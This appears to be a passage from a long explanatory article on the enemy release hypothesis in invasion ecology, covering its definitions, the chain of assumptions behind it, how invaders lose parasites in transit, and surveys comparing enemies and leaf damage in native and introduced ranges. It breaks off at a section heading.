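# The Enemy Release Hypothesis: Do Invasive Species Succeed Because They Escape Their Natural Enemies?

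## What the enemy release hypothesis claims

Ecologists use the enemy release hypothesis to explain why some species become far more abundant in regions where people have introduced them than in the regions where they evolved. According to the hypothesis, such a species arrives without many of the parasites, diseases, plant-eaters and predators that limited its numbers at home, and its population grows because they are missing.

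The Japanese beetle reached New Jersey with nursery plants some time before 1916. In Japan it was only a minor pest, but in North America it is now the most widespread and destructive insect pest of turf grass and nursery crops, as Simberloff and Ricciardi report in *Foreword to Chapter Three* (2020), part of their commentary on Charles Elton's classic book about invasions. By the end of the 1990s it lived in every US state east of the Mississippi except Florida. The insect is much the same in both places, so the explanation probably lies in its surroundings. American lawns and orchards may feed it better. Elton, an English ecologist, thought instead that this beetle and other insects like it did well because the new country had no effective natural enemies for them.

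A species' native range is the region where it evolved. When people carry it to another region, it becomes an introduced species there, and that region is part of its introduced range. An introduced species is invasive if it also spreads widely or becomes abundant in the new region, which most never do. A species' natural enemies are the parasites, pathogens, herbivores and predators that harm it, so a caterpillar is an enemy of the oak it feeds on. Specialist enemies attack one species or a few close relatives, while generalists attack many unrelated species. When a species arrives in a region where neither it nor any close relative has ever lived, generalists that can attack it may already be there, but its specialist enemies cannot be.

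### A century of definitions

In 1915 the Swiss botanist Albert Thellung wrote that newly introduced plants usually spread because the new area lacks their natural competitors and often some of their enemies. Heger, Jeschke and colleagues (2024), who collected the various definitions of the hypothesis in *Hypothesis Description*, know of no earlier statement of it and call Thellung's implicit. Thellung put competitors first, but the hypothesis that grew out of such remarks kept only the enemies.

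In 1927, Elton blamed the increase of the gypsy moth in North America on the absence of the parasites that keep it scarce in Europe. He returned to the theme at length in *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* (1958; second edition 2020), where one of his examples was eucalyptus, an Australian tree. Growers had brought it to California as seed, but to New Zealand and South Africa as young trees, which carried Australian insects that plagued the stands in both countries. When Elton wrote, the Californian trees had no plant-eating insects on them, native or introduced. The contrast is suggestive, but the three regions differ in much besides their insects, and it concerns the damage to the trees more than their spread. From 1983, however, many Australian eucalyptus pests turned up in California, perhaps because opponents of non-native trees had secretly released them, as Simberloff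 and Ricciardi note in *Foreword to Chapter Six* (2020).

Elton never tested the idea himself, and few ecologists cited his book until the early 1990s. By then ecologists were also paying attention to how few introduced species become invasive, and Mark Williamson did much to quantify this. In 1996 he and Alastair Fitter described what ecologists now call the tens rule, that roughly one species in ten gets through each successive step of an invasion. Three such steps would leave one species in a thousand. The rule is only a rough tendency, but any theory of invasion has to explain the many failures as well as the few successes. In *Is invasion success explained by the enemy release hypothesis?*, Colautti, Ricciardi and colleagues (2004) argue that every introduced species loses some enemies, so the loss alone cannot explain why a few of them become pests.

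Most later work cites the 2002 statement of the hypothesis by Ryan Keane and Michael Crawley, who wrote about plants. They proposed that a plant species introduced to a new region should experience less regulation by herbivores and other natural enemies, and therefore become more widespread and abundant. "Regulation" here means a check on growth that strengthens as the population gets denser and weakens as it thins out. Their argument had three premises: natural enemies are important regulators of plant populations, enemies in the introduced range harm native plants more than introduced ones, and plants can turn a drop in enemy regulation into faster population growth.

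The review *Enemy escape* identifies several assumptions behind the middle premise. Specialist enemies must usually fail to travel with their host. Specialists already living in the new region must be slow to shift onto the newcomer. Generalists there may well attack it, but must be unable to regulate it. Any of these assumptions can fail independently of the others.

The wording of the hypothesis changed as ecologists extended it from plants to fish, crabs and insects. Jeschke and colleagues (2012) chose a very broad version, in which "the absence of enemies in the exotic range" is a cause of invasion success. In 2024, two of the same ecologists, Tina Heger and Jonathan Jeschke, and three others replaced it with "A reduced pressure by enemies in the non-native range contributes to invasion success." They dropped "absence" because enemies are rarely wholly absent from the new range. Birds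 still ate the Japanese beetle in New Jersey, for example. "Pressure" combines the number of enemy species, the number of individuals of each, and how much harm each does to the invader. A species can therefore keep all its enemies and still be under less pressure, if they are scarcer or do less harm in the new range.

The other change, from "is a cause of" to "contributes to", was made to fit the vocabulary of formal databases of scientific claims. It also makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, because the definition sets no minimum size and a contribution of one percent would count. Most of the scientific argument is about how large the contribution is.

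### Five links in a chain

One can write the claim out as a chain in which every link has to hold:

1. The species loses natural enemies on the way to the introduced range.
2. Those enemies mattered at home, where they held the population below the level it could otherwise reach.
3. Enemies in the introduced range do not replace them.
4. The population gains: more individuals survive or reproduce, and numbers rise.
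5. The gain gives the species an edge over its native competitors.

Keane and Crawley's premises already contain most of this. Dividing the argument more finely is useful because a single study rarely tests more than one or two of the links, and many researchers show that a species has lost enemies and then write as if they had shown the rest.

Ecologists have argued longest over the assumption that enemies limit a species in its native range. In the mid-twentieth century, some held that enemies and competitors regulate most populations, and others denied it. The argument lasted partly because regulation shows up only in long records, which were scarce. *Enemy escape* cites a 1992 analysis by Ian Woiwod and Ilkka Hanski, who looked for density dependence (growth that slows as numbers rise) in yearly counts of insects. They detected it in 69 percent of 94 aphid species and 29 percent of 263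 moth species. When they excluded records shorter than 20 years, the figures rose to 84 and 57 percent. Regulation of some kind is therefore common, but the counts could not show whether enemies or crowding caused it, and losing enemies would be important only if enemies did.

There is direct evidence that natural enemies limit some species at home. Eelke Jongejans and colleagues studied the nodding thistle, which is invasive in the Americas and Oceania, in its native range. Removing the insects that eat its seeds raised population growth more than 2.5-fold. The experiment doesn't show whether the absence of these insects made the thistle a weed abroad, where soils, grazing and competitors also differ.

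Native generalists may start to replace a newcomer's lost enemies in its first season, but native specialists may take decades or centuries to adapt to it. J. B. Gillett proposed in 1962 that any species that becomes very abundant will sooner or later acquire specialist enemies. If he was right, release is temporary, and a study's result depends partly on when it was done. Elton himself expected native species to put up a good deal of opposition, both as enemies and as competitors. Ecologists now call this biotic resistance. It is the reverse of enemy release, because the local community limits the newcomer's success.

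The last two links are similar, but one can hold without the other. A plant may produce twice as many seeds as its relatives at home and still gain nothing against its new neighbors if there were already enough seeds and competition for light or water limits it. Better competitive ability also helps little on a disturbed roadside where the number of arriving seeds is the limit. Colautti and colleagues make this objection to studies that treat larger or more fertile plants as proof of release. The Asian tiger mosquito does gain a competitive advantage, however. It carries fewer infections of a gut parasite in newly invaded sites, and Brianna Aliabadi and Steven Juliano found that this helps it compete against a mosquito native to America.

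Enemy release explains a particular invasion only if all five links in the chain hold for that species. As a general explanation of invasions, it requires all five to hold together often, which is a strong requirement. If each link held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold in about one case in three. These figures are only illustrative, and the links are surely not independent in nature, but the arithmetic shows how the first link can be well supported while the general hypothesis is weak.

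### Reduction, release, and two ways to gain

Colautti and colleagues distinguish enemy reduction from enemy release, two ideas that much of the earlier literature had blurred. Enemy reduction means that a species has fewer enemy species, or suffers less attack, in its introduced range, whether or not this helps the population. Enemy release is enemy reduction that raises the introduced species' survival, reproduction or abundance. Counting parasites can therefore demonstrate reduction but not release, which requires evidence of an effect on the host.

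European beachgrass illustrates how a species can have fewer enemies (enemy reduction) without benefiting from the loss (enemy release). Julie Beckstead and Ingrid Parker found fewer disease-causing nematodes (microscopic worms) in the soil around an introduced population of the grass. But when they sterilized the soil to test the effect of the remaining soil organisms, germination, seedling survival and growth did not improve. On this evidence, the missing nematodes had made no measurable difference to the seedlings.

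Release from enemies can work in two ways. If a beetle eats much of a poorly defended plant's seed every year, removing the beetle raises seed production at once. Colautti and colleagues call this regulatory release. If the plant instead makes bitter chemicals that keep the beetle off, removing the beetle prevents hardly any damage. The plant may still benefit if the chemicals took a lot of resources to make and it can use those resources for growth or seeds. This is compensatory release. It may happen within the life of an individual plant, as it shifts resources, or over generations, as selection removes the genotypes that put the most resources into defense. The slower version is the idea behind the evolution of increased competitive ability, a hypothesis with its own tests.

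Regulatory and compensatory release can operate in the same population, but they require different evidence. Regulatory release requires enemies that did appreciable harm at home, whereas compensatory release can occur even if they did almost none, because the host benefits by putting fewer resources into defense. An experimenter who sprays insecticide on a well-defended plant in its native range for one summer could easily see no response and wrongly conclude that its enemies did not matter. Compensatory release gives little benefit if defenses use few resources, or if enemies in the new range provoke the same defenses as the old ones did. Colautti and colleagues expect the latter to happen more often where the newcomer has close relatives among the native species, since enemies move more easily between related hosts. They also doubt that a small reduction in defense could produce the dense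 stands typical of the worst invaders. That doubt seems reasonable, but settling it would require measuring the size of the effect.

Nearly twenty years later, Brian and Catford (2023) argue in *A mechanistic framework of enemy release* that the usual framing of the hypothesis still does not explicitly connect evidence of release to how well the species performs. In their account, the effect on performance depends on how much harm the enemies do, how diverse they are, and how the host adapts to their loss.

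### How ecologists test the links

No single kind of study tests every step of the hypothesis. Biogeographic comparisons examine one species in its native and introduced ranges, usually by counting its enemies or the damage they do, so they bear most directly on whether enemies are missing. Community comparisons test whether introduced species suffer less from enemies than native species living in the same place. Exclusion experiments use cages, pesticide or sterilized soil to keep enemies away from some individuals, then compare them with exposed ones. They are the most direct test of whether enemies affect survival and growth. In a common garden, researchers grow plants from native and introduced populations under the same conditions, so the remaining differences are mostly inherited. Studies of residence time, the number of years since a species arrived, track whether it gains new enemies.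 In classical biological control, people import an enemy from a pest's native range and release it to suppress the pest permanently. A few studies compare successful invaders with introduced species that failed or stayed harmless, to see whether the successful ones lost more enemies.

These designs do not all produce the same result. Colautti and colleagues found 25 studies from the preceding ten years, and 60 percent of them broadly supported the hypothesis. That support came mainly from comparisons between ranges and much less from comparisons with native neighbors. They counted each study once, as showing support, no effect or the opposite. This tally is easy to read, but it gives unequal studies equal weight, so a survey of 473 plant species counted as much as a study of a single pair of plants.

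Later reviewers mostly use effect sizes instead. An effect size expresses a difference on a standard scale, so reviewers can compare studies that measured different things in different units. Suppose that insects eat 10 percent of the leaf area of introduced plants and 15 percent of that of native plants, and that individual plants typically vary by about 10 percentage points around their average (the standard deviation). Dividing the difference of −5 points by 10 gives an effect size of −0.5, which means half a standard deviation less damage on the introduced plants. A difference in the number of parasites per fish can be expressed on the same scale.

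A meta-analysis combines effect sizes from many studies into a weighted average, in which more precise studies count for more. The usual weight is one divided by the variance of the estimate, a measure of its uncertainty. If the leaf study has a variance of 0.04, its weight is 25. If a smaller study finds an effect of +0.1 with a variance of 0.2, its weight is 5. The pooled effect is then (25 × −0.5 + 5 × 0.1) ÷ 30, which is −0.4. Counting positive and negative results would have given a tie. The calculation assumes that both studies estimate the same underlying difference, which is unlikely when different insects attack different plants. In most ecological meta-analyses, researchers therefore allow the true effect to vary between studies and then look for what explains the variation.

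Weighting cannot correct for bias in which studies ecologists conduct or publish. Colautti and colleagues suspected that ecologists tend to test for enemy release where they already have some reason to expect it, and that results showing no difference are less likely to be published. Either bias would make the average too favorable to the hypothesis.

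## How enemies are lost on the way, and when the loss should matter

The first step of the hypothesis, that a species loses enemies on the way, is the easiest to believe because the loss can happen at nearly every stage of the journey. Colautti and colleagues arrange these stages as five filters, from the host's whole native range down to the population that settles abroad. One filter excludes only enemies that the travelers never had, so counting it makes the loss look bigger than it is.

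### Five filters

Comparing a plant's whole native range with its introduced range can overstate the loss of enemies. A widespread plant may have 40 enemy species across a continent, but each population has only some of them, and colonists usually come from one or a few populations. Suppose 15 of the 40 live around the port from which the colonists sailed, and 12 of those 15 turn up in the introduced range. A comparison of the two ranges would show 28 missing enemies, although the colonists' own population lost only three. The other 25 had never attacked that population, so it gains nothing from their absence. Colautti and colleagues call the difference of 28 an apparent reduction.

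To measure how many enemies a species has lost, ecologists can trace its source population through shipping history or genetic markers and count only the enemies found there. The source is sometimes outside the native range. Most introduced aquatic species in the North American Great Lakes probably came from northwestern Europe, where they were already invaders. They should be compared with those European populations, which may already have lost some enemies.

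The next loss depends on chance, because the founders are only a sample of the source population. If a share p of hosts carries a parasite and n founders leave at random, the probability that none of them carries it is (1 − p)^n. With ten founders, this is about 0.90 for a parasite on one host in a hundred (p = 0.01), 0.35 for one host in ten (p = 0.1) and 0.001 for every second host (p = 0.5). Small groups therefore usually leave rare enemies behind but bring common ones. Larger groups bring more of them. A group of 29 founders has a 95 percent chance of bringing a parasite found on one host in ten, but it takes 299 founders to reach the same chance for a parasite on one host in a hundred. The formula assumes that founders are infected independently, but birds from one nest or saplings from one nursery row are more likely to be all infected or all clean.

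The number of parasite species a host leaves behind is a poor guide to the relief it gains. In a hypothetical example, a host has 40 parasite species, of which 20 each infect 1 percent of individuals, 10 each infect 10 percent and 10 each infect half. Ten founders will on average leave behind between 21 and 22 of these species, but the missing species caused less than 9 percent of the infections at home. Colautti and colleagues call the effect of this loss on the host uncertain, since the most common enemies typically do the most harm. A parasite that is rare because it kills its hosts quickly would be an exception.

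The host can also lose genetic variants by chance when a few individuals found a population. Ten founders with two copies of each gene carry twenty copies, so a resistance variant with a frequency of 5 percent is missing from all of them with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. Geneticists have found such losses of diversity in many introduced species, though not in all. Colautti and colleagues based a rival prediction on this loss, the increased susceptibility hypothesis, which says that a population founded by a few individuals may have fewer kinds of enemy but suffer more from each. They knew of no direct test.

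The remaining filters remove enemies that did live in the source population. Transport uptake depends on the form in which the host travels. Zebra mussels can cross an ocean as drifting larvae, which may lack the parasites of adult mussels, and Elton's Californian eucalypts came as seed. Importers may also pick out healthy-looking plants and animals. Torchin and Mitchell (2004) name uninfected life stages and small founding groups as ways an invasion filters out parasites. During transport, harsh conditions kill some enemies, and infected hosts are more likely to die than healthy ones. At establishment, many parasites fail because they need more than one host species. A parasitic fluke that must pass through a particular snail cannot complete its life cycle where no suitable snail lives.

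Colautti and colleagues call the effect of these last three filters a realized reduction, and expect it to improve the host's survival or reproduction. If only healthy hosts survive the journey, the filters should remove the most harmful enemies first, and regulatory release should be the more common kind. Native enemies that switch to the introduced host can still cancel the benefit, and comparing enemy lists between continents may not reveal that they have.

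### Lice on New Zealand's birds

Few researchers can say at which stage a parasite disappeared, because records of founding groups are scarce. New Zealand has such records for birds. MacLeod, Paterson and colleagues (2010), in *Parasites lost*, combined them with the notebooks of the collector Richard Meinertzhagen, who had recorded the chewing lice on 2,741 birds of 45 species outside New Zealand. For each species, they randomly drew as many birds from the notebooks as people had released in New Zealand, noted which lice those birds carried, and repeated the draw a thousand times.

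Of 109 louse species, about 12 percent "missed the boat", meaning no founder carried them. Another 38 percent reached New Zealand, but every bird species that carried them died out. About 20 percent arrived on a bird species that became established, but the lice disappeared anyway. The remaining 30 percent live in New Zealand today. The share that missed the boat fell to 5 percent when MacLeod and colleagues used only birds from Britain and Ireland, where most of the founders came from.

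Lice that died out with their hosts are irrelevant to enemy release because no host population remained to benefit. Of the 58 louse species with at least one successful host, about 5 percent were absent from the founding birds, 38 percent arrived but failed to persist, and 57 percent persisted. The formula predicts a similarly low rate of absence. Founding groups ranged from two birds to 1,133, and many numbered in the hundreds, so a louse had to be very rare to be absent from all of them.

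Lice that arrived may have failed to persist because they spread mainly by direct contact, largely from parents to young. In a small, scattered population, they may die with their hosts before they reach new ones. Lice persisted better on large birds, which tend to live longer, and, in the British and Irish data, on species that people had released in greater numbers. More mobile lice did worse, contrary to what MacLeod and colleagues had expected, perhaps because a louse that leaves its host is lost when the next host is far away.

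The study has weak points. Meinertzhagen is known to have faked some bird records, although MacLeod and colleagues kept to common species and checked many of his identifications against 314 slides. They also had to assume that people took birds at random. If people chose healthy ones, more lice were left behind than the simulation suggests. Lice may also be unusually likely to travel with their hosts, since they live on the host's body and need no second host species, whereas leaf-eating insects can't travel with a plant that people ship as clean seed.

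An invader can keep losing enemies as it spreads after arrival. *Parasites and pathogens lag behind their host* (Shine, Brown and colleagues, 2010) used a computer model that tracks individual hosts and parasites. It found that parasites are likely to be absent from the advancing edge of a host's range, because only a few individuals start each new outpost and they may carry no parasites. Suppose that ten hosts start each outpost, and that the parasite always recovers to one host in ten before the next group leaves. The parasite then has a 0.65 probability of surviving any one move, but only a 0.12 probability of surviving five in a row. An invader could therefore be free of a moderately common parasite at its front and heavily infected where it first landed.

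### What the loss is worth to a population

Losing an enemy helps a population only to the extent that the enemy was harming it. A standard model of population growth makes this relationship exact. The numbers below are hypothetical.

Let N be the number of individuals and K the number the habitat could support without enemies. Let r be the growth rate per head when the population is small, and m the rate per head at which enemies remove individuals, both per year. The population then changes at the rate rN(1 − N/K) − mN. Setting this to zero gives the number at which the population settles:

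N* = K(1 − m/r)

If m is as large as r, the population dies out. In the table, K = 1000 and each species is assumed to lose 70 percent of its enemy pressure in the introduced range.

| Invented species | r | m at home | m abroad | N* at home | N* abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing, heavy losses | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 400 | 820 |
| Slow-growing, light losses | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 900 | 970 |
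| Fast-growing, moderate losses | 2 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 850 | 955 |
| Fast-growing, heavy losses | 2 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 400 | 820 |

All four species would look alike in a survey of enemies, because each has lost the same proportion of them. Yet release more than doubles the numbers of the slow-growing species with heavy losses to enemies, and adds less than a tenth to those of the one with light losses. The fast-growing species with moderate losses reaches 850 without release, which is more than the slow-growing species with heavy losses reaches with it. An ecologist who found the fast-growing species abundant abroad and short of enemies could easily attribute its abundance to enemy release by mistake.

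In *When the novelty wears off*, Dickie, Allen and Waller (2025) believe that many successful invasive plants are in this position. They propose that rapid growth lets these plants dominate even while carrying many generalist enemies, which may then harm slower-growing native plants more.

The model treats enemy losses as a fixed rate per head, which is not regulation in Keane and Crawley's sense. If m rises in proportion to N, and the slow-growing species again settles at 400 at home, the same 70 percent cut raises it to about 690, compared with 820 under the fixed rate. With a fixed loss rate, release also roughly doubles a small population's growth, from 0.2 to 0.41 per head per year. If losses rise with density, enemies have little effect on a small population, so losing them hardly speeds its early growth.

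An average loss rate also does not show how evenly enemies spread their attack. Galmán, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Global test of the enemy release hypothesis reveals similar patterns of herbivory*, draw on older theory to argue that herbivores limit a plant population less when they concentrate on a few individuals, because the rest escape and reproduce. A plant species could therefore benefit abroad even if its average damage stayed the same, provided a few individuals took most of that damage there.

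### Three factors and seven contexts

Brian and Catford's framework separates three factors that the single number m combines: enemy impact, enemy diversity and host adaptation. It treats the benefit of release as their product. In *A Trip Back Home*, Núñez-Farfán, Velázquez-Márquez and colleagues (2024) translate these factors into field measurements: the harm that enemies do, how abundant they are and which tissues they eat, and whether the host has changed its defenses or its tolerance of damage. Impact and diversity are easy to confuse, but a plant that leaves behind ten species of leaf-eating insect may gain less than one that leaves behind a single species of seed-eating beetle.

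"Product" is probably best read as "joint result". Multiplying the three literally, with an unadapted host scored as zero, would imply that such a host could gain nothing, but regulatory release requires no adaptation.

Jimsonweed shows that a host may adapt little to losing its enemies. It went from Mexico to Spain in the sixteenth century, and its leaves suffer much less damage there. Núñez-Farfán and colleagues grew plants from two Spanish and two Mexican populations together at two sites in Mexico, expecting the Spanish plants to have weaker defenses. The Spanish plants had somewhat more damage where a generalist grasshopper was the main enemy, but less where a specialist beetle was common. Levels of the two main defensive alkaloids did not differ consistently between the two groups. The test was small, but the Spanish plants showed no clear loss of defense after some four centuries of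 lighter attack.

According to Brian and Catford, seven contexts modify the three factors. One is the kind of enemy, including its size, taxonomic group, feeding habits and the number of hosts it can use. Another is time since introduction, because enemies can catch up with a host or adapt to it. The number of introduction events also matters, because each new shipment samples the native range again and may bring a missing enemy. The newcomer's relatedness to native species affects how easily local enemies can switch to it. Host-enemy asynchronicity means that the two miss each other in time or space, as when a plant sets seed after the local seed-eaters have finished breeding.

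The last two contexts, resource availability and the strength of the trade-off between growth and defense, matter mostly for compensatory release. A plant in poor soil, for example, may be unable to grow more even if it puts fewer resources into defense.

An ecologist can use the framework's three factors and seven contexts to explain almost any result after the fact. The framework becomes testable only if researchers record the contexts and predict the direction of each one's effect in advance. Few have done so. Brian and Catford found that more than 80 percent of meta-analyses leave out ecological contexts that can alter their findings, and they use a re-analysis of one recent synthesis as an example.

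### Fast growers and rich soil

In 2006 the plant ecologist Dana Blumenthal had already combined two of these conditions in the resource-enemy release hypothesis, which holds that abundant resources and the loss of enemies work together. Plants of fertile habitats grow fast and can easily replace a lost leaf, so they put less into toxins and tough tissue. Their soft, nutritious leaves attract more herbivores and disease. Because these plants suffer most from their enemies at home, they should gain most from leaving them behind, and they should gain it in the same fertile or disturbed places that already favor fast growth.

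In the model, this means comparing the fast-growing species in the bottom row of the table with the slow-growing species that has light losses. Both shed 70 percent of their enemy pressure, but the fast grower gains 420 individuals and the well-defended slow grower gains 70. The fast grower gains more only if its losses to enemies are larger relative to its growth. In the third row, a species grows fast but has only moderate losses, and release adds little. Blumenthal's hypothesis therefore depends on how the ratio m/r varies among species, which cannot be determined from enemy counts alone.

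Dickie and colleagues accept that fast-growing plants tend to be poorly defended but draw nearly the opposite conclusion, because generalist enemies in the introduced range feed on the same soft tissue. Both views can be right if the advantage comes early and fades. It is also uncertain how much rich soil favors introduced plants. *Soil nutrient limitation and natural enemies promote the establishment of alien species* (2024) cites a meta-analysis in which introduced plants used added nitrogen better than native ones did, but also studies suggesting that more nutrients can suppress introduced plants.

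### Helpful partners stay behind too

The journey that removes a plant's enemies can also remove its pollinators, the animals that spread its seeds, and the soil microbes that help feed it. Ecologists call these partners mutualists, and the idea that their absence holds introduced species back is the missed mutualist hypothesis. It has received little attention. Moles, Dalrymple and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing the missed mutualist hypothesis*, searched a large database of scientific papers and found three that used the phrase in some form, against 1,084 that mentioned enemy release.

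A species can lose a partner in much the same ways as it loses enemies at the later filters. The two species may not travel to the same place, especially where biosecurity laws keep out stowaways. The partner may not tolerate the new climate or predators, or its first small population may die out by chance.

Moles and colleagues pooled the few studies that had measured pollination or seed dispersal in the same way in both ranges. On average, eight plant species had 1.9 times as many partner species in the native range as in the introduced range, and nine had 2.3 times as many interactions per unit of time. The gap was far wider in some cases, such as the wattle *Acacia longifolia*, which seed-dispersing animals visited about 14 times as often in its native Australia as in Portugal. With so few species, the averages are rough, and they are probably too low because plants that cannot live without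 their partners never establish populations to survey.

In a larger field test, *Introduced species shed friends as well as enemies*, Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2024) watched the flowers of ten plant species native to Europe for 15 minutes at a time, at three European sites and six Australian ones. The plants received 2.6 times as many visits from insects and other invertebrates in Europe as in Australia. Bird's-foot trefoil had six kinds of visitor in Europe and none in Australia. A parallel study of the same species found 5.8 times as much leaf damage in Europe, so the plants seem to have lost more of their enemies than of their flower visitors. Xirocostas and colleagues suggest that an insect risks little by trying an unfamiliar flower, whereas an unfamiliar leaf may be poisonous.

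Xirocostas and colleagues conclude that the benefits of enemy release outweigh the harm from missing partners. The two ratios alone cannot show that, because a lost pollinator visit and an uneaten leaf may not affect a population equally. The study counted visits but did not measure how much pollen the visitors moved or how much seed the plants set. In the model, missing partners lower the growth rate, r. The slow-growing species with heavy losses rises from 400 to 820 when its enemy losses fall to 0.09, but if poor pollination also cut r from 0.5 to 0.15, it would be back at 400.

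Most plants that become invasive probably avoid such a steep drop, either because a few efficient pollinators are enough or because they don't need any. Xirocostas and colleagues cite a South African beach daisy that adapted to reproduce asexually within 200 years of reaching Australia. A plant that no longer needs pollinators might also put the resources it used for nectar and showy petals into seeds, a form of compensatory release that comes from losing pollinators instead of enemies.

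## Surveys of the same species at home and abroad

Colautti and colleagues reviewed 25 studies. Twelve were biogeographic comparisons, and ten of these clearly supported the hypothesis. The two that covered the most species, one on plants and one on animals, appeared in the same issue of *Nature* in February 2003.

### The surveys of 2003

Charles Mitchell and Alison Power of Cornell University studied 473 randomly chosen European plant species that had naturalized in the United States, meaning they sustained wild populations there. For each species, they compared the fungi and viruses known to infect it in Europe and in the United States. On average, each species had 84 percent fewer fungi and 24 percent fewer viruses in the United States (summarized in Catford, Bode and Tilman, 2018, *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*).

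The fungi were rusts, smuts and powdery mildews, and the 84 percent is an average over wild plants and crops, which fared differently.

| Plants and pathogens | Pathogen species per plant in Europe | Share of these missing in the US | New species gained in the US, per 100 lost | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 401 wild plants, fungi | 3.1 | 98% | 7 | 90% |
| 72 crop plants, fungi | 6.1 | 85% | 25 | 64% |
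| All 473 plants, viruses | 0.49 | 45% | 45 | 24% |

Wild plant species had an average of about three of these fungi in Europe and lost nearly all of them. They gained an average of 0.2 new ones in the United States, leaving them with about 0.3, a tenth of the number at home. Crops lost a smaller share and gained more, perhaps because farmers ship them repeatedly and grow them densely over large areas. The plants lost a smaller share of their viruses than of these fungi, possibly because the fungi infect a narrower range of hosts. The plants also had only one recorded virus for every two species in Europe, so a few missed or extra records would change the virus percentage considerably.

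Mitchell and Power also checked whether the plants had fewer pathogens in the United States only because they occupied less ground there. Widespread plants had more pathogens in both ranges, but at any given range size, plants had fewer in the United States.

They then found that the plants that had lost the most pathogens were more often on official lists of noxious and invasive weeds. This finding bears more directly on why some introduced species become pests than a count of pathogens does. Colautti and colleagues object that governments define "noxious" and "invasive" poorly and inconsistently, so a listing is an uncertain measure of a plant's abundance. The result is also a correlation, so it does not establish that losing pathogens made these plants weeds.

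Mark Torchin of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and four colleagues conducted the animal survey, which compared the parasites of 26 species of mollusks, crustaceans, fishes, birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles. According to innovations-report's *Researchers find invasive species are healthy species*, a repost of the university's press release, an animal had 16 parasite species at home on average and brought fewer than three of them to a new region, where about four others infected it. The total therefore fell to about seven, a reduction of 56 percent.

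Torchin's team also compared prevalence, the percentage of hosts that are infected, and found that on average it was less than half as high in introduced populations. The difference came mainly from parasite species that were missing there. Those that had traveled with their hosts were about as common as in native populations, so an invader that brings a harmful parasite along may get no relief from it.

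Results vary widely around these averages. Introduced black rats kept 38 percent of their native parasites, about twice the usual share, possibly because ships have repeatedly carried rats to the same ports. According to Colautti and colleagues, Torchin and other colleagues found in an earlier survey of marine invaders that introduced populations had fewer parasite species than native ones but more than twice the average prevalence. The size of the loss also depends on how long ago a species was introduced. In *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants’ introduced and native ranges*, Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues (2010) found six times as many pathogens on plants introduced 400 years ago as on those introduced 40 years ago.

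### Uneven searching

Researchers record more parasites in a species the more they study it, and they have usually studied it more in its native range. Torchin's team randomly picked 26 studies on the parasites of the rat, the rabbit and the mosquitofish, three species that people have spread around the world. Only five dealt with parasites in the introduced ranges.

A hypothetical fish species has the same 20 parasite species in both ranges, each infecting 1 percent of fish. Parasitologists examine 1,000 fish at home and 100 abroad. At home they will almost certainly find all 20 parasites. Abroad, the probability of finding any one parasite is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63, so they will find about 13. Comparing the two lists would suggest that the fish had lost about a third of its parasite species, although it had lost none. Colautti and colleagues expect this bias to be worst for recent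 invaders, which have had little time to spread or to attract parasitologists.

Both teams tried to correct for uneven search effort. Torchin's team averaged the number of parasites per population over areas of standard size, instead of adding up every parasite recorded in a range. Mitchell and Power adjusted for range size, which helps because widespread plants are studied more and host more pathogens. Neither adjustment fully corrects for a region where few people have looked.

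Range-wide lists can also hide a loss of enemies. A smut fungus infects the flowers of the campion *Silene latifolia*, a European wildflower now common in North America. The fungus lives on both continents, so a list would show no change. But when Lorne Wolfe surveyed 86 populations of the plant, he found the fungus in 36 percent of the native ones and only 8 percent of the introduced ones.

### Starlings and the wrong home population

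Comparing an introduced population with the species' whole native range can exaggerate how many parasites it has lost. Parasitologists have recorded 79 species of parasitic worm in European starlings in the Eastern Hemisphere and 35 in North America, an apparent loss of 56 percent. But the starlings that founded the North American population were probably not a random sample from all over Eurasia. When ecologists corrected for this, they found no evidence that the number of worm species had fallen after the birds colonized North America.

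The estimate thus went from a loss of more than half to no detectable loss. Prevalence figures also suggest that the starlings gained little relief from parasites. One parasitologist found worms in about 97 percent of the birds examined in Belgium and North Africa, and another found them in 90 percent of those examined in North America.

The correction would probably matter less for plants that arrived as clean seed, because they can lose nearly all their leaf diseases wherever the seed came from. The 84 percent reduction in fungi may therefore be partly an artifact but still reflect a large real loss. Tracing the source of all 473 plants would show how large the real loss is, but the records are unlikely to exist for most of them.

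### Measuring damage with the same eyes

Ecologists can avoid uneven lists of enemies by measuring enemy damage the same way in both ranges. *The great escape* (Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2019 survey that did this for 16 herbaceous plant species native to Europe and introduced to Australia. The researchers worked at five European sites, from Madrid to Tartu in Estonia, and seven Australian ones, from Hobart to Brisbane. At each site they aimed to examine ten leaves on at least 12 plants of each species they found.

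Zoe Xirocostas made all 11,600 estimates, judging by eye what percentage of each leaf animals had eaten or damaged. When she and her colleagues measured some of the leaves digitally, her estimates were within 1 percent of the measurements. Her estimates may still be slightly too high or too low, but because one person made them all, the error should be much the same on both continents.

They report an effect size of 1.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.66. This is a different scale from the effect size that divides a difference by the standard deviation. Here the number is the natural logarithm of a ratio:

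ln(damage at home ÷ damage abroad) = 1.88

A log ratio of 1.88 corresponds to a ratio of e^1.88, or 6.55, so leaves suffered about six and a half times as much damage in Europe as in Australia. The interval of 1.10 to 2.66 converts to a range of 3 to 14 times. A log ratio of zero would mean equal damage.

The ratio of damage at home to damage abroad does not show how much the plants lost. A ratio of 6.55 could mean damage of 6.55 percent at home and 1 percent abroad, or 65.5 percent and 10 percent. The smaller difference could have little effect on a plant, while the larger one could be the reason it survives.

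All 16 species had more damage in Europe, although the difference was statistically clear for only half of them. If each species were equally likely to have more damage in either place, all 16 would have more in Europe about once in 65,000 trials. The species shared sites, so their results were not fully independent, but chance is still a poor explanation.

Xirocostas and colleagues expected the gap to be smaller for plants that had been in Australia longer or occupied more of it, and in warmer or wetter places. They found no evidence for any of this. They acknowledge that a moderate trend could easily go unnoticed with 16 species, although they did find that plants that had been there longer had spread over a larger area.

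The choice of species probably affected the result too. The team left out plants against which Australia had released biological control agents, since releasing them restores the plants' enemies. That was sensible, but it means the average doesn't describe all European plants in Australia. The team also chose only species that were widespread on both continents, so the survey cannot show whether plants that failed in Australia would have escaped as much damage.

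### A larger survey finds no difference

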